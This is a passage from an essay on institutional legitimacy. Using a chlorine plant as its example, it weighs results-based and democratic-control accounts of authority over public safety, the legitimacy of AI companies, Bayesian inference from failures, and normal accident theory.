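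*N* = *T*(*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Small changes to the assumptions move the answer a long way.

| Incumbent's yearly risk after reform | Successor's yearly risk, first three years | Successor's yearly risk afterwards | Years until expected accidents are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.5% | 21 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 9 |
| Even chance of 1% or 2% | 4% | 0.5% | 10.5 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.8% | 48 |

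In the second row, a better handover halves the successor's early risk, and the time it takes to catch up falls from 21 years to 9. The third row assumes an even chance that the reform leaves the incumbent's yearly risk at 2%. The incumbent's expected yearly risk is then 1.5%, and the original 21 years falls to 10.5. The last row changes the successor's long-run risk. At 0.8% instead of 0.5%, the successor takes 48 years to catch up, and at 1% it never does.

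The choice also depends on how long the plant will run. On the original figures, a government that cares only about accidents should keep the reformed incumbent if it plans to close the plant in ten years. If the plant will run for 40 years, the successor is better, with about 0.31 expected accidents against 0.40 for the incumbent.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model adds up accidents, so a safe decade later can offset a disaster now, but some harm is irreversible. If one accident would kill hundreds of people or make the town uninhabitable, the successor's better record in its twentieth year won't help people harmed in its second. On the original figures, the chance of at least one accident in the first three years is about 11.5% under the successor and 3% under the incumbent. The people who live beside the plant during the changeover bear this extra risk, and many of those who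 benefit later may not have moved there yet.

When the harm is irreversible, it may be better to stop the activity while the successor prepares. Suppose nobody runs the plant for three years and the successor then starts at 0.5%. If shutting down is safe, the successor is never behind on accidents, but people go without the plant's product for three years. This works only if the crew can learn without running the plant, for example by studying the drawings and training on a simulator. If the 4% reflects mistakes that people stop making only after real practice, a pause just postpones them. A pause may also be too dangerous, as when a city needs the chlorine to treat its drinking water.

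The model also uses exact yearly risks, but in practice these are rough estimates, and a single accident isn't enough to determine them. A recommendation to replace the incumbent is much stronger if it holds across the whole plausible range. The figures leave out differences in severity, the cost of a changeover, and the effect on other companies. If a government always keeps a failed operator because changing over is risky, other operators have less reason to be careful.

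### Who measures the results

An institution often produces the figures used to judge it. If a plant counts its own leaks and its managers earn a bonus for a low count, they may lower the count without preventing any leaks. Roberts (2024), in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence*, warns that legitimacy based on output is hard to measure and open to manipulation. Roberts adds that technology companies have often responded with bans or threats of legal action when outside researchers have tried to examine their platforms.

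Buchanan and Keohane have a partial reply, which borrows from the economics of used cars. If a seller won't let a mechanic look at the car, the buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong with it. Similarly, outsiders may not know how often a plant leaks, but they can easily see that its operator refuses to release the log. Buchanan and Keohane hold that persistent refusal creates a presumption that an institution is illegitimate.

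Buchanan and Keohane also point out that outsiders may have information that insiders lack. A local hospital knows how many patients arrived with damaged lungs, a supplier knows how many replacement valves the plant ordered, and a neighbour has photographs of a yellow cloud. The managers can't predict when someone will combine this information, so they have a reason to behave well beforehand. Buchanan and Keohane call this "productive uncertainty". It works best where many independent groups are watching, as in human rights and environmental protection, and probably less well for a little-known standards committee. The used-car comparison is also limited, because the plant's neighbours mostly can't walk away as a car buyer can.

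A regulator can inspect how an institution works as well as what it achieves. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt (2010) adds "throughput" to input and output as criteria for legitimacy. Throughput is the efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness of the process between the two. Because serious accidents are rare, an inspector may learn more from checking whether safety valves were tested than from counting past accidents.

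### Whether good results give a right to decide

Suppose a retired engineer living next door understands the chlorine tank better than the plant's manager does. The staff would have fewer accidents if they obeyed her, yet she has no right to give them orders. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Her knowledge gives the staff a reason to take her advice, but it isn't obvious why it would put them under an obligation to her. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* raises a related objection, that the thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate.

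Raz does not think passing the test is enough to give someone authority, although he does not rely on this point in his reply to Darwall. The point would deal with the example of the engineer, but it leaves open what else a person needs to have authority. Buchanan and Keohane avoid part of the difficulty because comparative benefit is only one of their criteria.

Results can matter even if competence alone does not confer authority. Bad enough results could take away a company's right to decide, although good results may never be able to give it that right, as some democratic theorists maintain. And if a legislature could properly authorise either of two candidates, their likely accident rates are an obvious basis for choosing between them.

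### When results fail in a crisis

An institution that bases its whole claim to authority on results has little to fall back on when the results are bad. The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1991) describes this problem in authoritarian governments in *Democracy's Third Wave*. At least 30 countries became democracies between 1974 and 1990, partly, he argues, because democratic values had spread so widely that authoritarian rulers came to depend on successful performance to justify their rule. When their economies, or sometimes their armies, failed, they lost what he calls "performance legitimacy". His book *The Third Wave* calls this predicament the performance dilemma.

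Democratic governments can also lose support if they fail for long enough, but Huntington thinks they depend less on performance. Most democracies survived the Great Depression. According to *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy*, a research brief from Stanford University's CDDRL, one common explanation for more recent democratic decline is that voters turned against democratic governments that had failed to deliver growth and prosperity. Other scholars blame elected leaders who undermine democracy.

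"The dictator's two dilemmas", in *The Strategist*, reports survey findings that people with traditional values tend to grant their government more legitimacy, while those with liberal democratic values tend to be more critical. If the policies that produce growth also modernise a society and weaken traditional values, an authoritarian government's success may erode its support.

Huntington's argument concerns perceived legitimacy, and private bodies can face the same problem. Suppose a company has always answered its critics by pointing to thirty years without an accident. After a leak, it can no longer give that answer, and neighbours may ignore its warning siren when they most need to obey it. The government may also face pressure to remove the company before a successor is ready, which would make the changeover more dangerous.

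Defenders of performance-based accounts can reply that an institution's authority ought to weaken when the results that justified it disappear. That seems right for a lasting failure, but public confidence can collapse suddenly when the expected benefit of keeping the institution has hardly changed. The accounts also require comparing the institution with the alternatives, not reacting to one event. The practical remedy is to give the institution other support, such as a clear legal mandate, outside inspectors and a way for the neighbours to challenge its decisions. Scharpf, in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, treats the euro crisis as a failure of output legitimacy for the European monetary union. In his earlier work on the nation state, input and output arguments had complemented each other.

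### Incumbents that are costly to replace

If the risks of a transition count against replacing a company, the company has a motive to increase them. It might keep its operating manuals secret, buy equipment that only its own staff can repair, and sign contracts that stop those staff from working for anyone else. In the worked example, this could raise a successor's early risk from 2% a year to 4%. Total expected accidents under the successor would then take 21 years, rather than 9, to equal those under the company, which could cite safety as a reason to leave it in charge.

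If a changeover is dangerous, a government deciding whether to replace the company today has to count that danger, even if the company caused it, because the neighbours face it either way. But the danger should not count in favour of the company's legitimacy, and the government can make the company pay to reduce it. For example, it could order the company to hand over its manuals and train a second crew, then reconsider replacing it in two years. Requiring these steps in the original licence, before any accident, would be more effective. A reserve power to reassign the function, set in law beforehand, would also make the threat of replacement more believable.

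Roberts describes a commercial version of the problem. Some technology platforms ran at a loss for years on investors' money, which made them popular and kept competitors out, and then changed their terms once they had a large enough share of the market. By then customers had little choice. Roberts also describes governments that increasingly depend on these companies for public services, which makes it harder for officials to threaten to stop using them.

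### Large technology firms

Roberts applies both sides of Scharpf's distinction to the control that large technology firms such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon have over AI. The firms do poorly on input. A small, unrepresentative group decides how to design and govern the systems. Users accept terms and conditions, but often only because switching is hard or there is no real alternative. Other people never get to accept anything. For example, when a police force buys software that predicts who will commit crimes, the people the software profiles have no say in the purchase.

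Some firms have consulted the public, but Roberts finds that these consultations are generally small and unrepresentative, and focus on vague questions about values rather than on the firms' core business. Roberts also cites the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a sign that internal controls may fail when they conflict with commercial incentives.

The verdict on output is less clear, and Roberts calls the firms' output legitimacy "questionable". Roberts credits them with products that have supported education, healthcare and access to information, but also cites discriminatory hiring tools, invasions of privacy, and disinformation that contributed to ethnic violence. Popularity is weak evidence that a company's practices are morally acceptable. Uber's customers, for example, have opposed regulation because they wanted cheap rides.

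Roberts describes the evidence fairly but doesn't estimate how many of the benefits or harms would have occurred under other control. Roberts acknowledges that governments can regulate badly, through limited expertise or rivalry between departments, and that regulation can entrench established firms. Roberts still judges that most regulatory efforts benefit the public somewhat, given how flawed the industry's self-regulation is, and recommends outside technical audits and compulsory disclosure. These forms of oversight leave the firms in charge of their systems. Anyone arguing for replacing the firms would need to name a particular successor and estimate how it would perform in its first years.

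## Judging an institution by who controls it

Suppose two chemical plants store the same amount of chlorine and neither has had an accident in thirty years. One owner decides alone how large the tank should be, while the other needs approval from the town's elected council. If legitimacy depends on results, the two plants are equally legitimate. On a democratic-control account, legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to an institution can direct, contest and remove it as equals, so a good safety record doesn't by itself make the first plant legitimate.

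Results can also only be judged against a goal. Erman and Furendal object that people who judge AI governance by its outcomes treat its goals as settled and overlook who settled them. For example, a company may be very good at meeting its own target for risk even if nobody else agreed to that target.

Applied to private bodies, the democratic-control argument runs as follows.

1. Power over people's basic interests, such as their physical safety, is legitimate only if those people control it as equals.
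2. Some private bodies hold such power.
3. Markets and company boards do not give the people concerned that control.
4. Those private bodies therefore lack legitimacy, however good their record.

Markets and boards give some people control, but unequally. Customers influence a company by buying or not buying from it, so a large buyer has more influence than a small one, and someone who lives near a chlorine plant but buys no chlorine has no influence of this kind. Shareholders usually vote in proportion to their shares.

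### The kindly master

One source of the claim about equal control is the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit tests rival ideas of freedom on a slave whose kind master never interferes. Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and this master leaves every door open. Pettit objects that a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes is still in charge. He therefore defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere at will in a person's choices. His modern example is an employer who may dismiss staff at will, so that even if the employer is tolerant, the staff can speak their minds only while the tolerance lasts.

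A company with a chlorine tank can be compared to a slave owner even though it gives its neighbours no orders. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) also counts it as interference to replace one of a person's options with a worse one, for example by making a harm more likely. If the company doubles the size of its tank, the woman next door can still stay in her house, but only with a higher chance of breathing chlorine. If the company can do this whenever it likes, it has power over her even if it never does it.

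Pettit objects to such power only when it affects the basic liberties, the choices people need in order to live well in their society, such as where to live and how to manage their own affairs. He considers people protected enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and sometimes social pressure achieves this without a law. A resident who keeps quiet at a public meeting because the plant manager could sack her son has good reason for deference.

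The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that this view makes domination inescapable. Any group of people could join forces against someone, so everyone would live under the power of countless groups. Pettit answers by distinguishing power that people have from power they might acquire. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him in throwing her out. If they don't know they agree, they don't yet have that power. Ten chemical firms that have never spoken to one another don't jointly dominate a town, but a trade association that coordinates them might.

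A safety body can dominate people even when its intentions are good. Pettit imagines lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who is fit to swim, and he thinks they would dominate the bathers they protect. A standards committee with unlimited power to decide which heaters people may install would be in the same position.

Using Pettit's theory to judge a company's legitimacy stretches it. He treats relations between citizens, including those with the companies they form, as a matter of social justice, and applies the question of legitimacy only to the state. His remedy for corporate power is a state that protects people from it without dominating them itself, which does not imply that the neighbours should run the plant.

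### Equality that people can see

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by starting from equality. He argues that people disagree about what serves everyone's interests, and that each person's judgement is fallible and tends to favour the kind of life they know. If one group settles these disagreements for everyone, the others can't see that their interests count equally, even if the group tries hard to be fair. Giving each person an equal say treats them as equals in a way that all of them can recognise, which Christiano calls public equality.

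Suppose the plant manager, who lives twenty miles upwind, thinks the jobs justify a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident each year. He may be right, but the people downwind have only his word that he gave their health as much weight as his payroll. An elected council could choose the same figure, but those residents would at least have had a part in choosing it.

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) makes a similar argument about the companies that run social networks, search engines and AI systems. Lazar argues that a body that appoints itself to settle moral disputes for others fails to respect their equal ability to judge them. He rejects republican freedom, partly because he thinks nobody can eliminate the mere possibility of interference. He relies instead on protection from the risk of wrongful interference, equality between people, and a community's ability to shape the terms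 it lives under. Someone who finds Pettit's idea of freedom too demanding can therefore still accept that those subject to power should control it.

### Whether only results can justify a say

Richard Arneson denies that people have any basic claim to an equal say. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he points out that a vote gives each voter a small share of power over other people. He thinks nobody has a right to such power unless the system granting it protects everyone's fundamental rights better than the alternatives would. If a board of engineers would prevent deaths that an elected council would allow, the people who would die under the council have a much stronger complaint than those who would lose a vote under the board.

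A defender of public equality can object that the people who decide that the engineers do better are usually the engineers themselves, or the company that pays them. This is a good reason to distrust them, but Arneson can accept it, because it shows only that democratic control tends to produce better results when rulers are biased. The two sides disagree about cases like the two plants, where the results are the same and everyone knows it, because Arneson would see no reason to prefer either plant.

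The example of the kindly master is meant to show that it matters who holds power over a person, even if they never use it. Most people think the slave has a complaint, although her master doesn't interfere with her. Arneson's side can reply that real masters often turned cruel, and that people may be reacting to this risk even when the story rules it out. Pettit distinguishes the likelihood that the master will interfere from his power to do so, and says the power remains a worry however small the likelihood becomes. The example supports him, though perhaps less firmly than he supposes, because it is hard to imagine a master who poses no risk at all.

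Even if the complaint about power is sound, it has to be weighed against lives. Lazar allows that a grave and urgent threat may justify unaccountable power, but says such cases should be rare. In other cases, he thinks people should resolve the objection whenever they can do so without too great a sacrifice, rather than outweigh it with benefits. If an elected council's oversight raised the plant's yearly accident risk from 1% to 1.01%, the added risk might be acceptable. If it raised the risk to 10%, few residents would want the oversight. The claim about equal control is most convincing as a strong presumption, which supports only a weaker conclusion. A good record doesn't remove the complaint against an uncontrolled company, but it may sometimes justify leaving the company in place.

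### Owning, selling and ruling

A company can also deny that it holds the relevant kind of power. It can argue that it owns a tank and sells chlorine, that its customers and staff agreed to deal with it, and that this does not look like ruling anyone. Pettit's theory gives this argument some support, because he holds that an offer someone can refuse adds an option without removing any. On this view, a shop that starts selling a new heater dominates nobody.

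Consent may justify much of what a company does to its customers, but it can't justify the risk the company imposes on its neighbours, who were never asked and never agreed.

Although employees sign contracts, Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that employers still govern them, because managers issue orders and can punish disobedience. Employers usually answer that anyone may resign. Anderson replies that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians were free to emigrate. According to Lazar, she holds that the same moral standards should apply to firms and states because both can issue coercive directives.

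Lazar extends the argument to power that involves no orders. He defines governing as settling, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the basic norms of an institution or community. Software can do this by making a forbidden act impossible. In Meta's virtual world, Horizons, a boundary around each user's avatar stops others from groping it, so nobody needs a rule against groping. Lazar then imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city where people spend most of their time and whose designers have removed every option they dislike. The designers never have to threaten or punish anyone, because nobody can disobey, but they still decide how everyone may live, and it remains reasonable to ask what gives them the right. He thinks AI companies do something similar when they train a model to refuse certain requests.

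Owners can reply that a decision falls within their own domain, which is a better defence than "we don't rule". Lazar concedes that when people use power within a domain where they properly have sole authority, their right to use it needs little further justification. A woman may decide who sits in her kitchen without holding a vote, for example. The dispute is then about where the domain ends. A company that owns a chlorine tank may choose the tank's colour, but ownership doesn't show that it may also choose how much chlorine people on the next street might breathe.

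Consent justifies a company's power better in some markets than in others. Lazar thinks people won't give up the systems that connect them because the benefits are too great, and if so, their agreement to the terms of service doesn't prove much. But he also says that people who could resist a power and choose not to are endorsing it to a small degree. According to Pettit, Kolodny lists conditions that make unequal power less objectionable, including that it is occasional, limited to a few matters or easy to escape. Someone who uses a chatbot once a week and could switch to a rival in a minute is barely subject to its developer's power. A hospital that has built its records around one developer's model, and would need two years to leave, is in a much weaker position.

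Different private bodies therefore need different arguments. Lazar applies his strictest standards to power that governs, so they suit an online platform or an employer. The chlorine company hardly governs its neighbours in this sense, because it sets few norms for them apart from the siren. Pettit's account fits the neighbours' case better, because it applies even if the company only makes their options harder to pursue.

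### Control through legislation

The most serious objection is that people already control companies by electing legislatures, which can license a plant, limit the size of its tank or ban chlorine. Pettit cannot easily dismiss this objection, since he relies on the state to protect people from corporate power.

But a legislature's power to pass a law is different from a law in force. Pettit counts staff as dominated when the law lets their employer dismiss them at will, even though the legislature could change that law. Whether the public controls a company likewise depends on the laws in force, and has to be judged one decision at a time. If a statute caps the tank at 50 tonnes and inspectors enforce it, the owner no longer decides whether to store 100, but if it requires only reasonable care, he still decides most of what matters to the neighbours.

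A legislature also needs the knowledge and the will to use its powers. Erman and Furendal describe a narrative in which AI is inherently hard to understand and ill-informed politicians are likely to do harm if they regulate it alone. They note that OpenAI's chief executive advised a US Senate subcommittee and met lawmakers and European leaders privately, and that the company lobbied over the European Union's AI Act. Politicians may well need such advice, but if they depend on a company to tell them what to require of it, they control it less than their constitutional powers suggest.

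The objection still holds in many cases. If a parliament debates the size of chlorine tanks, leaves the choice to operators and reviews that decision every few years, it has come close to delegating authority to them. But it has not authorised anyone if it has never considered the matter.

### What technology companies lack

Erman and Furendal apply the idea of authorisation to the global governance of AI. They distinguish three kinds of authority that non-state bodies may have.

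- Epistemic authority comes from being trusted to judge what counts as knowledge. Research papers from OpenAI and DeepMind, for example, inform regulation.
- Market authority is influence over economic and political decisions. They cite Microsoft, which bought the coding platform GitHub and invested in OpenAI.
- Moral authority comes from pursuing goals that people generally regard as good. They mention AlgorithmWatch, which works to keep automated decisions consistent with democratic values.

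None of these is permission to decide for others. Erman and Furendal reserve the term "democratic agents" for bodies that people have authorised to make policy or law on their behalf. The authorisation can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when their governments appoint members of the European Commission. Technology companies have neither kind. Even a company that faithfully passed on citizens' concerns would not qualify, because those citizens would not have authorised it to decide for them.

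A company can be what Erman and Furendal call an "agent of democracy", which supports values such as transparency and accountability in how it makes decisions. For example, it might publish its safety tests and invite criticism of them. This doesn't bring the company any closer to having a mandate, but Erman and Furendal think it could make later democratisation easier, provided it isn't just a way of winning customers' trust.

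Erman and Furendal's argument leaves private bodies a way to gain a mandate. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, is a private organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal observe that states typically delegate such tasks to civil society groups rather than companies, and they call the prospects for technology companies bleak. This is mostly a prediction about what states will do, since the idea of indirect authorisation does not exclude companies. If a parliament appointed a firm to test AI models, set the terms and could dismiss it, the firm would have a mandate. One might still object that the firm's stake in the results could bias it, but this is a separate issue from whether it is authorised.

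### Better procedure without public authorship

Many companies respond to criticism by improving their procedures. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook, now Meta, created to review its decisions about users' posts. Lazar finds the board's decisions often justified, or at least reasonable, and its procedures impeccable. He still denies that it has legitimate authority to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally.

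Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, criticises the board in similar terms but uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy. On this view, court-like procedures can persuade people that Meta moderates posts fairly, but not that Meta should have so much power over public speech. For that, Abiri thinks, people need to see the rules as the work of a political community they belong to.

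In an earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) makes the same argument about Anthropic, which trains its Claude AI models on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. Publishing the principles helps people see the company's aims, but the company chose them. Abiri proposes that citizens draft such a document through public hearings and assemblies, and that the law require or strongly encourage developers to train their models on it.

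People can believe an institution is legitimate even if it has no right to decide. Abiri's later article cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts, raised the perceived legitimacy of online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. The respondents thought better of the censorship because it followed rules, although they had gained no power over it. So if a chemical company publishes a rulebook after a leak and public trust recovers, the recovery is not evidence that the company now has the right to decide.

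Letting the public write a model's constitution may not give the public control either. Lazar points out that the principles in Claude's first constitution overlapped and conflicted, with no order of priority, so the model did most of the interpreting. A citizens' assembly could easily produce a document just as vague, and the company's training methods and the model would then determine what it meant in practice. To control the decisions, the public would also need someone who could check how the company applied the text and order the company to change.

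### Which reforms move control

After an accident, a company typically apologises, appoints a new head of safety and buys better valves. If we judge the company by results, these measures count to the extent that they reduce the risk. On a democratic-control account, they don't affect the company's legitimacy unless they give control to the people subject to its power.

A useful test of a reform is whether the company could reverse it on its own. If the owner appoints a safety board, pays its members and can dissolve it, he has promised to use his power well but has kept it. Residents gain some control if they elect the board and it can read the plant's logs and forbid the managers to refill a tank. Taking control away from the company isn't enough if it passes to a successor that is accountable to nobody, or to a minister whom nobody can question or remove.

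Apologies matter more in Kolodny's theory. He objects to subordination, in which one person ranks below another, and he thinks this depends partly on how the two behave and what they feel. Pettit infers that the stronger party can end subordination by refusing to use or endorse their power. A manager who sincerely stops treating the neighbours as a nuisance might therefore repair part of his relationship with them, even though he could still enlarge the tank.

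An accident can also reveal a defect that was there all along. Pettit describes people who learn only afterwards that someone had power over their basic choices, and realise they were less free than they had thought. After a leak, a town may learn that nobody outside the plant could have stopped the managers from overfilling the tank. On this account, the company had lacked legitimacy from the start.

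If a company lacks legitimacy because its power is unchecked, so does every other company with the same unchecked power, including those that have never had an accident. A government that takes control only of the company that had the accident therefore needs another reason to single it out, such as evidence that its managers are incompetent. Otherwise, the government should extend the same controls to the whole industry.

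### Four cases compared

The two kinds of account lead to the same verdict on some institutions and different verdicts on others. In the table, "controlled" means under democratic control, and the verdicts are based on the simple form of each kind of account.

| Institution | If legitimacy depends on results | If legitimacy depends on control |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled and successful | Legitimate | Legitimate |
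| Controlled and failing | In doubt, if a feasible alternative would do much better | Legitimate, and those who control it should choose between reform and replacement |
| Uncontrolled and successful | Legitimate | Not legitimate until people gain control, though the same operator may stay |
| Uncontrolled and failing | In doubt, if a feasible alternative would do much better | Not legitimate, and a more competent operator would not be enough |

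A chlorine leak at a waterworks run by an elected board might injure several people. Lazar gives two reasons why democratic authorisation partly excuses the board if it made an honest mistake. People who authorised the board, or could have taken part and chose not to, have a weaker complaint about the risks it took on their behalf. The board was also acting for a community that has its own duty to ensure it is governed responsibly. Both reasons apply only if the board followed proper procedures carefully. If it hid earlier leaks, it loses the excuse, and voters never really controlled it because they couldn't correct problems they didn't know about.

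The excuse is weakest for an injured child, who had no vote, or for residents of a street whom the rest of the town always outvotes. Christiano himself holds that an elected assembly loses its authority if it strips some citizens of their basic rights. A board that put every dangerous tank beside the same poor district might lose its authority on that ground, even if its members won each election fairly.

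The sharpest disagreement is over the private company with thirty safe years and no outside control. The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems, because the government can leave the company in place and put its main safety decisions under an elected council. If the accident rate stays the same, people who care only about results lose little. The choice is harder when the council would make worse decisions than the company, and then it matters how much worse, as it did in the reply to Arneson.

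People who agree that an uncontrolled company has failed may still disagree about the remedy. Someone concerned with results might transfer its plant to a more competent firm with the same freedom to decide, while someone concerned with control might keep the old firm and let residents overrule it. If a tank at the plant is leaking gas, competence has to come first, because residents can't exercise much control while they are fleeing. The government can write the residents' powers into the new firm's licence so that it doesn't become another uncontrolled operator.

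### People outside the controlling state

Suppose the plant stands a mile from a national border and the wind usually blows across it. The town's elected council controls the plant, but the people most likely to breathe the gas have no vote there. If power over people's safety is legitimate only under their equal control, the council's control is not enough. Public ownership wouldn't solve this either, because it would give the power to the citizens of only one country. The people across the border might be worse off if they found a foreign state harder to sue than a company.

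How many outsiders should have a say depends on how one defines the relevant group. Lazar says authority must come from the community subject to the power. Erman and Furendal use a broader idea from democratic theory, that those affected by a decision should have a direct or indirect say in it on equal terms. The people downwind are clearly affected, whether or not anyone governs them. For a widely used AI system, the affected group may include much of the world, and no election covers it. Erman and Furendal accept that citizens find it hard to follow and influence decisions made several levels above their daily lives. Scholars have often hoped that campaign groups would represent such people in global bodies, but Erman and Furendal point out that companies are far more prominent than campaigners in AI.

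Pettit's solution relies on states. He defines a free person relative to a particular society, and holds that an international order should protect whole peoples from domination by one another and by multinational bodies. The country downwind could, for example, secure a treaty that lets its inspectors enter the plant and halt its operation. This gives residents indirect control if their government answers to them, but if they live under a dictator, he has the control instead. Other republican writers prefer more cosmopolitan arrangements, which would avoid that difficulty but would need institutions that mostly don't exist.

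For AI developers that operate worldwide, Abiri suggests that national or city forums write basic rules and that other places add their own, since a single global set of rules rarely wins recognition everywhere. Even if people accept rules made this way, they gain control over only some decisions. A country can set conditions on how a model answers its own residents and exclude a developer that refuses them, but it has much less power over whether a developer abroad trains a dangerous model. If the developer's home state regulates that decision well, people elsewhere are safer, but they still depend on the goodwill of a government they can't vote out.

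## What a failure shows about an institution

A government has to decide what a failure shows about an institution, whether legitimacy depends on results or on control. One accident is a very small sample. A well-run plant with bad luck and a badly run plant can have the same leak, so how much the leak should change anyone's opinion of the plant depends on how often each kind has one.

### One failure in ten years

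Suppose an institution is either sound, with a 1% chance of a failure each year, or unsound, with a 10% chance. An observer at first thinks the two equally likely. The institution then has exactly one failure in ten years.

A sound institution has this record with probability 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.1%. (The 10 is there because the failure could fall in any of the ten years.) For an unsound institution the probability is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 38.7%. Since both kinds were equally likely to begin with, the chance that this one is unsound is

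0.387 / (0.387 + 0.091) ≈ 0.81.

If a government replaced every institution with this record, about one in five of those it removed would therefore be sound. Even after ten years without a failure, an institution still has a 28% chance of being unsound, because an unsound institution has about a 35% chance of getting through that period without one, compared with 90% for a sound institution.

How an institution behaves after a failure is also evidence. If unsound institutions conceal a failure half the time and sound ones a tenth of the time, discovering that this institution hid its failure raises the chance that it is unsound from 81% to about 95%. On these figures, the concealment is slightly stronger evidence than the failure, because concealment is five times as common among unsound institutions as among sound ones, while a record of exactly one failure is only about four times as common.

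| What the observer learns about ten years | Chance that the institution is unsound |
|---|---|
| No failure | 28% |
| One failure, which the institution disclosed | 70% |
| One failure, with nothing known about disclosure | 81% |
| One failure, which the institution concealed | 95% |
| Two failures, with nothing known about disclosure | 98% |

These results depend heavily on the 50% starting point. If only one institution in ten is unsound, a single failure raises the chance that the institution is unsound to 32%, and concealment then raises it to 70%. The calculation also assumes that there are only two kinds of institution, that each year's risk is the same and independent of the others, and that every failure eventually comes to light. The last assumption is doubtful. If concealed failures never come to light, a clean public record leaves a 40% chance that the institution is unsound,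 rather than 28%. The 81% applies to the institution at the time of the failure, and the institution may change afterwards. Even if we knew it was unsound, that wouldn't prove that the available successor is better.

### Near misses

When failures are disasters, even an unsound institution will probably go a century without one. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is 0.01% for a sound institution and 0.1% for an unsound one. Ten years without a disaster then lower the chance that the institution is unsound only from 50% to 49.8%, so the clean record is very weak evidence. If near misses are a hundred times as common as disasters, their yearly chances are 1% and 10%, the same as the chances of failure in the first example. For an observer who can count near misses, a ten-year record of them is therefore as informative as the ten-year record of failures was in that example.

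*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped avert failure, and argues that organisations find it harder to learn from them than from obvious failures. If a valve sticks when the tank happens to be half empty, nobody gets hurt, and a manager may conclude that the plant copes well with stuck valves.

The number of reported near misses is also ambiguous. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA, co-authored by the business professor Peter Madsen, which found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. A careful plant may therefore report more near misses than a careless one. If a sound plant has ten a year and notices nine, while an unsound plant has thirty and notices six, the unsound plant's log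 looks better. An inspector needs to find out how hard the staff look for near misses, for example by comparing the log with the repair records.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* (1999) that technologies with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, will have accidents whoever runs them. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't readily see or understand. It is tightly coupled if its processes move fast and operators can't pause them or isolate a failed part. In a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine in some unforeseen way and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow calls this a normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system, not because it happens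 often.

One of his examples of an unforeseen interaction is the accident on the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where the oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past the packing around a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, and the water spread the oil. No designer had intended a connection between the tank and the engine room.

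Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can interact. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, concludes that some complex systems with catastrophic potential are too dangerous to exist, no matter how hard people try.

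Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work for long periods with very few disasters, are more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and attributed their safety to four features: agreement throughout the organisation that safety and performance both come first, a culture of reliability, thorough learning from accidents and near misses, and extensive backup. If they are right, a disaster is evidence that an institution lacked some of these features, and a successor that had them would be safer.

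Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. They argue that the supposedly reliable organisations mostly run systems that are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. The aircraft carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather. They also think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or separate parts that don't need to be connected.

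This criticism brings the two schools closer together. Perrow thinks that better organisation and technology made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, so both he and his critics trace its safety partly to changes in the system. On this view, good management can improve safety, but mainly if managers are willing to redesign the system they run.

If Perrow is right about a particular technology, an accident shows much less about the institution. Suppose the technology is so hazardous that a sound operator has an 8% yearly chance of failure and an unsound one 10%. One failure in ten years raises the chance that the operator is unsound from 50% to only 51%. Replacing an unsound operator would at best reduce the yearly risk from 10% to 8%, and that 8% would remain for as long as anyone used the technology.

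### One chemical, four owners

A Union Carbide pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, stored large amounts of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people when it leaked from the company's plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Perrow recounts that the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, inspected the West Virginia plant shortly after Bhopal and found nothing wrong. Nine months later, a similar leak there of a less toxic gas put about 135 people in hospital.

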